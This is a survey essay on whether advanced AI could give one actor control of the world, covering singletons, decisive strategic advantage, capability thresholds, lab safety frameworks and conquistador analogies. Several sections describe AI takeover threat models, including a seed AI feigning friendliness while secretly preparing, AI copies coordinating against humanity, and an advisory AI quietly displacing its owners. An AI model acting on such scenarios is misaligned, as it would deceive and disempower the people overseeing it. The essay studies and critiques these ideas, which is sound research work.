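# Whether advanced AI could give one actor control of the world without destroying most of its value

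## What it would mean to control the world

World domination through artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical outcome in which one actor gains lasting control of the whole planet because its AI is far better than anyone else's. The actor might be a government, a company, a small group of people, or an AI system acting for itself. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sorted expert opinion on such outcomes into three camps. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" think that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise every opponent easily. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" agree about how powerful the technology will become, but expect people to lose control of it and then to die out or lose all say over their future. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without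 giving anyone a weapon that overturns the balance of power among states. Many experts do not commit to a single camp.

Even if advanced AI could give one actor control of the world, as some writers argue, that actor might be left with a ruined planet. Whether control is possible and whether it would be worth having are separate questions, and the answers to both depend on terms that writers define differently.

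### Names for advanced AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the concept for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and defined it by its effects instead of its resemblance to a human mind. He thought that three kinds of system would probably qualify:

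- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then transforms civilisation.
- AI that could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-based technology advanced enough to drive such a transition directly.

A surveillance system could therefore count as transformative, and could help somebody hold a world empire together, even if it were useless at chemistry or law. Forecasters often quantify the concept, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

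Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across most kinds of cognitive work. Writers disagree about which humans to compare it with. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence), use the median person. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the most competent people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that one system can easily pass one definition and fail another. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, noted that neither man had given a definition or a test. Kanchwala (2026),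 in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, still expects AGI to take two to three years.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest", a definition that Karnofsky quotes. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. They still expect it to be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit what any intelligence can do.

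Recent US government usage has made the term "superintelligence" less clear. An executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order keeps the old legal definition of AI, so the official term covers both a spam filter and a machine that outperforms entire fields of researchers.

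The phrase "God-like AI" goes back to Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, who felt that the abbreviation "AGI" did not convey the enormity of the technology. In *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI*, an essay for the *Financial Times*, Hogarth (2023) described a superintelligent computer that learns on its own and "can transform the world around it". This description leaves open nearly everything that matters for world control, including how capable the AI would be and who would have the power. Hogarth uses the phrase as another name for AGI, but later contrasts a God-like AGI with one that is merely "human level". Transforming the world could mean curing most diseases or defeating every army at once. Hogarth warns of a force beyond human control, but also describes companies that have convinced themselves all will be well as long as they control it.

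### Singletons and decisive advantages

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. That body can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or, less obviously, a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else. A world government on Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach, because the colonies would also be making decisions at the highest level.

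A singleton could be good or bad. Bostrom thought that one could end arms races and solve other problems that many independent powers cannot, and he judged it more likely than not that one will eventually form. But he also saw that a bad singleton would harm a whole civilisation. Today, a badly run state falls behind its competitors and loses people to emigration, and it can copy ideas and technology from its neighbours. These correctives would not work on a bad world regime, which might last for ever if its surveillance were good enough.

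A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which an actor could create a singleton. In 2014 Bostrom defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". Sotala (2018) adopts and refines this definition in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. An actor could have this advantage without using it. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2014) distinguishes whether one project will get far enough ahead from whether it will then use its lead to form a singleton.

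Whether an actor has this advantage also depends on the period and on its rivals. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing now. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, building superintelligence a week before China would not by itself give the United States supremacy, because that depends on the size of the gap in capability. Under the definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the holder must be able to get its way by every lever of power and keep that position indefinitely. This is a far stronger claim than victory in a war, so evidence that AI could win a war does not establish it.

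"Complete world domination" is hard to test for, so Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the opening post of a blog series, proposes a narrower test. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can unilaterally stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues to advance, and if it would plausibly have the political will to do so. Pimpale expects AI of the current kind to take months or years to go from human level to strong superintelligence, with several projects close together. Pimpale reasons that an actor able to permanently halt its rivals' progress in such a race, while continuing its own, would eventually dominate without first having to conquer anyone.

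The condition about willingness departs from Bostrom, who treated ability and willingness separately. Pimpale argues that an option no leader would take, even in retaliation, hardly counts as an advantage. That is sensible for judging what a given government might do, but it makes the answer depend on guesses about how leaders behave under pressure. The test also includes cases that few people would call domination, such as an enforceable treaty that pools AI research in one international project and punishes defectors. Pimpale counts this case because the countries leading the project would jointly hold the advantage. Since a freeze on new technology leaves existing nuclear weapons in place, Pimpale adds that the actor also needs a way around retaliation, or its rivals could deter it.

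### Destroying, defeating and ruling

People arguing about AI and world power often treat three different abilities as one: destroying the world, defeating every rival, and then ruling a world that is still worth having.

Destruction requires the least capability. Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war. Sotala calls a position strong enough to threaten human society with catastrophe a "major strategic advantage", where catastrophe means serious global harm and at least ten million deaths. An AI system might reach that position without any prospect of ruling, and might be destroyed in the catastrophe it caused.

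To defeat every rival, an actor has to remove their power to resist and retaliate, and survive the attempt, but this would not make it their ruler. IAPS's analysis treats China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has lost power or the country has ceased to be a great power. Either could happen with China's cities intact and no foreign official governing them.

A ruler must go on preventing challenges, including those from its own side, and must keep enough people and industry alive for the position to be worth holding. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that won an AI race might not stay stable at home. According to the EA Forum's entry, domination may also be much harder to achieve than the threat of destruction, because the dominant power might have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. Evidence that AI would help to build a terrible weapon is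 therefore directly relevant to the risk of destruction, but it is only weak evidence about whether one actor could rule the world.

### Who would hold the power

An advantage that is valuable to a state can be useless to a company. A state or an alliance can benefit from some weapons just by revealing them, because rivals may back down before anyone fires. Pimpale calls these public capabilities. A company that revealed such a weapon would risk its own government seizing it. In the discussion under Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to be able to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. An AI company trying to seize power would probably have to rely on a hidden weapon, such as a secret drone swarm, which cannot frighten anyone into yielding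 while it stays secret.

Small groups may also be willing to do things that a government would not consider. Pimpale imagines a biological weapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few who are immune. A terrorist group might see it as a route to power, but a democratic state would gain no advantage from it, since nearly everyone the state exists to protect would die.

An AI system could benefit from a position that would be useless to any human rival. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it. If the AI has aims of its own, it effectively runs the firm, and the owners lose power. The extreme case, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against the wishes of their builders, is usually called AI takeover. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a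 decisive advantage could replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy, or that a superintelligence that escaped control could end up at the top of the hierarchy itself.

A very capable AI is not necessarily a single actor. Grace notes that all the copies of one system might together outperform the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different owners would be using them for different goals. She adds that new technologies usually turn out this way.

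### What there is to lose

"Most of what is valuable" has at least three meanings. It can mean the people now alive. It can mean what they have built, including cities, farms and power grids, as well as courts, universities and habits of government, which a war can destroy even where the buildings survive. Or it can mean the resources open to later generations, on Earth and perhaps far beyond it. Bostrom listed a race to colonise space as one of the dangers of a divided world, because it would use up the "cosmic commons", the shared stock of resources beyond Earth.

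Philosophers who give great weight to later generations accept that humanity cannot last forever. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves observes that the eventual heat death of the universe makes extinction inevitable, so she treats the catastrophe as extinction that comes too early. The loss then includes all the value that a longer human future could have been expected to contain.

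The same event can destroy most of the world's value under one of the three meanings and preserve it under another. Suppose a war killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild. Someone who gives the distant future full weight might conclude that most of what is valuable had survived, while someone who looks at the dead would find that conclusion monstrous. If a permanent tyranny seized power without bloodshed, every living person and every city would survive, but later generations might lose nearly everything. The outcome also depends on the victor's values. A government that wants to rule a prosperous world has a reason to spare its rivals' cities, whereas an AI system with aims unlike ours might have a use only for the energy and raw materials.

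Whether one actor could take control of the world without destroying most of its value therefore depends on how much capability control would require, whether anyone could reach it far enough ahead of everyone else for it to be decisive, and what the attempt would destroy.

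## How much capability might be enough

The capability threshold is the level of ability at which control of the world first becomes possible. Proposals for it range from an AI that invents technology no human could to hundreds of millions of copies of an AI no better than a skilled professional. Some of the lower proposals also describe a lesser result, in which an AI gains a good deal of power or causes a catastrophe without coming to rule anything.

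### Technology beyond human reach

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the most dramatic scenario in a 2008 essay. He imagined an AI that designs molecular machinery, gets ordinary laboratories to make the first parts, and soon has its own manufacturing, which is far faster than human industry. Such an AI could start with no army, no factories and very little money. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) quotes the essay's remark that "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else" as the extreme case of an AI that never has enough resources.

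Living cells are molecular machines, so physics seems to allow artificial ones. It is much less certain that any mind could design them with little trial and error. Yudkowsky's scenario begins with the problem of how proteins fold, and AI systems now predict protein structures far better than people can, as Bales notes. These predictions have helped biologists a great deal, but nobody has used them to build an independent industrial base.

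In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect the worst problems to arise once AI substantially surpasses humanity "in all strategically relevant activities", rather than from any one invention. They think superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction, but they do not assume that a government could use it to rule the world. When they consider a US government project to build such AI, they list turning a lead in capability into a decisive advantage as a separate difficulty, alongside avoiding war and keeping the AI under control.

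Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relies on much less new science. He wrote in 2024 that a decisive military advantage would not require godlike advances. He expects superintelligence to do the work of a billion or more scientists and engineers, allowing its owner to make decades of ordinary military progress in a few years. Amadori and colleagues quote his prediction that "pre-superintelligence militaries would become hopelessly outclassed". Many of the weapons he has in mind are better and far more numerous versions of familiar ones, such as drones, sensors and missile interceptors.

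Although this makes only modest demands on physics, it requires AI far beyond AGI. Aschenbrenner's scenario needs a billion superhuman researchers, as well as automated factories to build what they design. He accepts that unknown scientific limits and practical frictions could slow progress. Even military superiority would not give the leader control if the loser could still retaliate, and *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that several demanding technical conditions would have to hold before the leader could reduce that danger enough.

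### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom's threshold does not depend on a particular weapon. In the chapter that Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 8*, he listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world:

- Intelligence amplification, for improving itself.
- Strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control.
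- Hacking, for stealing computers, money and infrastructure.
- Technology research, for creating weapons, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover.

Bostrom calls these abilities "super" only if they substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that beat every human hacker would still lack the hacking superpower if the world's defenders, using their own AI, could together keep it out.

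Bostrom thinks an AI can use one superpower to acquire the others. For example, an AI that is extremely good at AI research can give itself the social skills it lacks. A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* suggested that a superhuman persuader could get human researchers to improve it, and that an AI that excelled at hacking or business could raise money to fund that work. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a "seed AI" that gradually takes over most of the work of improving itself. It acquires the superpowers it is missing, then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly before it acts openly.

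Each of these conversions takes time, and other people can react. Readers of Grace's summary also discussed a scenario in which a trading AI buys a large share of the world's wealth. One feared that its owner would spend the money on more powerful AI, while another replied that the world would permanently shut the stock markets before it tolerated such dominance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes solving technical problems from strategic competence, which means anticipating how others will respond and adapting when a plan fails. Anyone who proposes a takeover scenario has to explain why the AI would be good at this too. Strategising is on Bostrom's list, but an AI that began with a talent for AI research might have had little practice against real opponents.

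Some critics doubt that greater intelligence leads to power. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to slightly better mental faculties than those of other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that brain size and complexity had increased much more before humans appeared, without producing similar dominance. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes the danger seriously but concedes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled what happens to mice.

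*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom's book uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence. This weakens the argument that an AI with one of the six superpowers could gain the others, because that argument is most convincing if all six depend on a single underlying ability.

### A few powerful skills

Carlsmith sets a lower bar. He defines "advanced capability" as outperforming the best humans on "some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. An AI that excelled at military planning and persuasion would qualify even if it were bad at chemistry, so it need not be a superintelligence.

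Besides skill, Carlsmith requires that the AI make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that it understand reasonably well what it would gain from power over people. The feasibility of such systems is only the first of six premises in his argument. Later premises include that people deploy them, that some of them seek power in unintended ways, and that their efforts add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. When he published the report, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route at about 5% by 2070. A year later he raised it to more than 10%.

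"Significant power" also falls well short of control. Generals and chief executives have it but still face rivals, laws and subordinates who can refuse orders. Carlsmith's argument does not require any single system to overcome all these obstacles, because he counts the combined power of many systems. His threshold is therefore more useful for judging when AI takeover becomes a serious possibility than for judging when one government or company could dominate the others.

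### Human-level AI in very large numbers

Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI with roughly human abilities would be enough if there were sufficient copies of it. He imagines a system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. His figures come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the brain, and he assumes that the system arrives around 2036. The calculation goes as follows:

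1. Training the system takes about 10³⁰ calculations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ calculations per second.
3. The computing that went into training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years of work, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million.
5. Shared out over a single year, the same computing runs about 300 million copies.

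That many copies would be over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, reserves included, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thinks the copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and could also find cheaper ways to run themselves, which might soon bring their number into the billions.

The number of copies depends on the ratio of the compute used to train a model to the compute needed to run it. Karnofsky assumes that running a model takes about a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure for running and keeping his for training reduces the total to about 32 million copies. However, he notes that using all of her central assumptions would give a higher total than his own.

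Current language models have a far smaller ratio. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and generating text takes about two. The computing used to train a model could therefore generate three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever its size. Suppose a model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, and a copy working at human pace generates ten tokens a second. The same computing could then generate 90 trillion tokens, which is 9 trillion seconds of work, or enough to run about 285,000 copies for a year. This estimate is a thousand times smaller than Karnofsky's, though further training by trial and error would raise the estimate and the need to reread long documents would lower it.

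By his figures, 300 million copies would also need at least 30 million Nvidia H100 chips, because each chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, enough for ten copies. Those chips would draw about 20 gigawatts of electricity, not counting cooling. Newer chips are more efficient, but the estimate clearly applies to a world with much larger training runs than today's. We can't use it to judge what a company could do the day after it built a human-level system by current methods.

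Faster thinking can partly make up for having fewer AIs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the AI 2027 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which 300,000 superhuman researchers work at 60 times human speed. They do as many hours of thinking as 18 million people, or about 6% of Karnofsky's total.

Karnofsky's threshold is higher than "human-level" suggests. Each AI copy needs only human-level ability, but hundreds of millions of copies would be extremely capable together. Bostrom counts a large enough group of lesser minds as a kind of superintelligence, in the chapter covered by *Superintelligence 5*. If well coordinated, the copies might also pass the test set by Genewein and colleagues, who compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts.

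He also assumes that the copies work together against humanity, and leaves the reasons for later. He considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI and will balance one another, and replies that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. That is a good answer if the AIs are all on the same side, but it doesn't show that one government could rule the world with obedient AI, because its rivals would have obedient copies too.

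### Enough for a catastrophe

Sotala's "major strategic advantage" requires the least capability. It is enough to cause a catastrophe but not necessarily to rule the world. An AI could gain it with a few "crucial capabilities", such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare, even if it were unremarkable at everything else. Some critics dismiss superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions, and Sotala replies that an AI needs to be dangerous in only one or two of them.

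The better the world's defences are, the more skilled an AI must be at biological warfare to pose a major risk, so the threshold is not fixed.

An AI might also act long before it was likely to win. Sotala imagines two AI systems that could each gain a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to strike when its chances are best, even if those chances are slim. Several weak systems might do terrible damage in this way before people contained them. The resulting disorder could make a more capable AI harder to stop later.

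*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (November 2025) concluded that AI did not yet seem to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society. It also identified no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority. Both judgements predate the models of 2026, and the paper described the ability to forecast such breakthroughs as almost non-existent.

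### What it takes to disempower people

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, distinguishes three things that AI takeover might do to people. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives for themselves. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

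Bales argues that powerful AI would not necessarily make humans powerless, because power over people differs from power to do things. Illegitimate power over somebody comes at that person's expense, but one party can gain power to do things without others losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and with it the power to do more, while the patients gain power as well. The standard reasons for expecting AI to seek power concern the power to do things, so showing that humans would lose out requires a further argument.

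The mildest kind of domination requires only that AI systems could control people if they chose to. Numerous, capable systems running crucial military and economic functions would plausibly have that power. Using it would make sense only within a limited range of ability, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weak AI could not control people, and an overwhelmingly strong one would have little reason to, since it would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. Bales thinks AI might pass through this zone as it improves, but that the zone might not exist.

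Large-scale incapacitation would take much more capability. By the most direct route, AI systems would have to be able to seize nearly all resources and have goals so open-ended that no amount was ever enough. Even if disenfranchised, humanity might keep most of the Earth and flourish there while AI systems controlled the rest of the Milky Way, but this would also require the AI systems to be enormously powerful.

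Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's assumptions, but notably weaker otherwise. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

### Compared with whom, and how suddenly

A capability threshold can be absolute, meaning a fixed level of ability such as being able to do any scientist's job, or relative, meaning a lead over someone else. Writers who have different kinds in mind can easily misunderstand each other.

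Bostrom's superpowers are a relative measure of capability, but he also defines an absolute one, the "wise singleton sustainability threshold". A set of abilities passes it if a patient, united actor with no opponents could use them to take over much of the reachable universe. He thinks ordinary human intelligence is enough. He may be right, but the threshold leaves out the main difficulty of gaining control of the Earth, which is that other people will resist. An actor that already rules the Earth needs much less ability than one still trying to gain control.

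A state seeking control would need an advantage over other states and their AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a system that could crush today's armies might be no use against a rival whose AI is only slightly worse. An AI system acting on its own would need an advantage over humanity and any AI that remains loyal to humans. An AI could therefore be strong enough to give its owner an advantage in war but too weak to overthrow that owner.

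The threshold for control can be sharp or gradual. If it is sharp, a small improvement in capability takes an actor from almost no chance of control to near-certainty. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of mere months could be decisive relies on something like a sharp threshold. In the passage Amadori and colleagues quote, he says that months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. If power rises gradually with capability, rivals have more time to notice, copy the leader or resist.

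Sotala describes a takeover with no decisive moment. Companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to AI systems because doing so benefits them, until the systems make all the decisions and nobody can do without them. But gradual growth in capability does not guarantee a gradual transfer of power. Karnofsky compares AI takeover to a revolution, in which a population mostly obeys until it sees a chance to act together. A steady rise in the number and skill of AI systems might therefore give little warning of a sudden takeover.

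### What AI companies measure

The leading AI companies have their own capability thresholds and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four. The first covers help with chemical and biological weapons for people with basic technical training, and the second covers such help for well-funded teams that lack a world-leading specialist. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could, through sabotage, make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The fourth covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power".

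That wording comes close to the subject of world control, but the test behind it is narrower, because for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by 9, a doubled rate would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Such a result would show that AI was improving very fast, but not whether rivals were improving just as fast or what an army could do with the improved AI. Anthropic also recommends that companies limit what insiders, including the chief executive, can do with AI at this level, which would make it harder for a small group to seize power.

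OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). The last two roughly correspond to Bostrom's hacking and intelligence amplification. Social manipulation has no counterpart because OpenAI deals with persuasion outside the framework, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The framework also omits strategising and economic productivity. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way.

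In September 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This ability is formidable in absolute terms, but whether it is a superpower in Bostrom's sense depends on how well defenders can use AI of their own.

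The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyber attack, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also addresses AI that might undermine human control. Because it includes manipulation, it is a little closer to Bostrom's list than OpenAI's framework is.

OpenAI has since suggested a kind of relative threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with limits that change as safety methods and human capabilities improve. The proposal does not yet specify those limits, and it compares AI with people in general, not one AI owner with another.

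None of these thresholds measures the capacity for world control. That capacity depends partly on rivals' AI, defences and nuclear forces, which no test of a single model can measure.

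## Past conquests and monopolies as evidence

Nobody can run an experiment on taking over the world, so people who argue about the capability threshold look for past cases in which one group far outclassed another. They often cite the rise of humans over other apes, the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century, the Industrial Revolution, and the years when only the United States had atomic bombs. Humans and the conquistadors won overwhelmingly, but no industrial power conquered the world, and the United States never used its nuclear monopoly to try.

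### Humans and other apes

Bostrom's claim that slightly better minds made humanity dominant rests on a comparison with our closest relatives. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same basic layout. More than eight billion people now live on Earth, while wild chimpanzees number in the low hundreds of thousands, and every great ape species except our own is endangered. Humans brought this about by hunting and clearing forests, not by fighting a war, and the apes could not stop them.

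Humans gained most of their power through cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds to it. Chimpanzees copy one another's tricks, such as cracking nuts with stones, but build very little on them. Brain size alone does not explain human power. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out. A human without the right culture can be helpless. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of hunger and exhaustion in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived well. Their companion John King survived because the local people took him in.

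An AI would not need 300,000 years, because it learns from the written record of human culture, and its copies could share new discoveries almost at once. But its human opponents have the same record. Unlike them, the apes did not know they were in a contest, and could not form an alliance or sabotage the other side. Humans overtook the apes by going from almost no cumulative culture to a great deal of it. There may be no comparable step above us, and we cannot tell from the history of apes whether there is. If there is one, a modest improvement in design could again bring an enormous increase in power.

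### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, wrote about three conquistadors in a post for the research group AI Impacts. They had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered. He argued that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world with technology and cunning "not that much better" than its opponents', so an AI might manage it too. The figures below are his.

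| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the conquest | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |
| Target | Aztec empire, several million people | Inca empire, much bigger | Key ports around the Indian Ocean |
| European troops | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Epidemic | Smallpox, partway through | Already under way | No part in his success |
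| Political division | Subject cities rebelled | Civil war | Local conflicts |

Most of the soldiers who took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, were local warriors. Between 80,000 and 200,000 of them fought beside Cortés's 1,000 Spaniards, many from Tlaxcala and other cities that resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them as well. In Peru, Pizarro seized the emperor at a supposedly peaceful meeting, gave orders through him for months, killed him, and then allied with some of the Inca generals.

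In the discussion under Grace's guide to Bostrom, one reader objected that the Spanish conquest was hardly a victory by a few hundred men. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have local help too. He suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which had the AI as its strategic adviser, and that when the fighting ended the AI would somehow be in charge. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines robots fighting all of humanity at once, but it doesn't explain how the adviser would displace the people it had helped. The Tlaxcalans also knew almost nothing about Spain when they chose their ally, whereas a government choosing an AI ally could study what happened to them and would probably have other AI systems to consult.

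Disease is the other common objection. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with a second Spanish expedition and killed people on every side. Kokotajlo points out that Cortés had taken the emperor hostage before it arrived, and that the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought hard the following year. He thinks disease helped mainly by causing chaos that the invaders could exploit. If he is right, the American cases support the narrower conclusion that a small force can conquer a much larger society already in turmoil.

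Kokotajlo may also underestimate the gap in technology. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and expert training would have taken over Mexico, and guesses that the Spanish owed much of their success to strategic and diplomatic skill learned in earlier conquests. But the Aztecs and Incas had no iron weapons, horses or ocean-going ships, and Eurasian armies had been using iron for more than two thousand years. The gap was much smaller in the Indian Ocean, where some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did, and he achieved less there. He took ports but did not conquer the empires behind them. He captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 but failed to take Aden in 1513, so Portugal never fully closed the Red Sea route to its competitors.

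Kokotajlo is also wrong to suggest that the conquistadors succeeded nearly every time. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the expedition against Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Kokotajlo admitted that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read some history books and that his overall opinion had not changed.

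Much less of society survived in the Americas than in Asia, where the states around the Portuguese ports mostly carried on. Estimates of the population before the conquest vary enormously, but many historians think that central Mexico lost 80–90% of its people within about a century, and that Peru's losses were on a similar scale. Most died in epidemics, and others died from war, famine and forced labour. Winter notes in *Conquest* that the priest Bartolomé de Las Casas described massacres by both Cortés and Pizarro in his account of 1542. The Spanish destroyed temples, burned books and built Mexico City on the ruins of Tenochtitlan. Even so, millions of people still speak Quechua or Nahuatl, the main languages of the Inca and Aztec empires.

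The Spanish had good reason to keep their subjects alive, because they wanted them to farm and to mine silver. Most of these subjects died anyway, from diseases the conquerors did not understand and could not control.

### A thirty-year lead

The Industrial Revolution can help us estimate how large a technological lead a conqueror would need. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts for the sake of argument Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A "soft takeoff" is this kind of continuous progress spread over many projects, rather than a sudden leap by one of them. Kokotajlo still sees at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

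Kokotajlo compares military power using Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results from differences in strength. A player who is 400 points ahead has an expected score of about 91%. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points ahead of the entire world of 1910. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He then divides the 30 years by how much faster change becomes, so a lead of 3 years should be enough if change is 10 times faster, and 0.3 years (less than four months) if it is 100 times faster.

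In Kokotajlo's model, each project publishes some innovations and keeps others secret, and it can use its own secrets as well as everything public. The project with the most secrets is therefore ahead of each rival, even if the rivals together invent far more.

A calculation shows how much this depends on secrecy. Suppose the leader makes 11 innovations a year and each of nine rivals makes 10. If all ten keep their innovations secret, after ten years the leader has 110 and each rival has 100, so the leader is a year ahead. If all ten publish half, the leader can use 560 and each rival can use 555. Each rival gains 55.5 a year, so the lead is only about a month. Kokotajlo expects a real gap to widen faster, because a project with more innovations would innovate more quickly.

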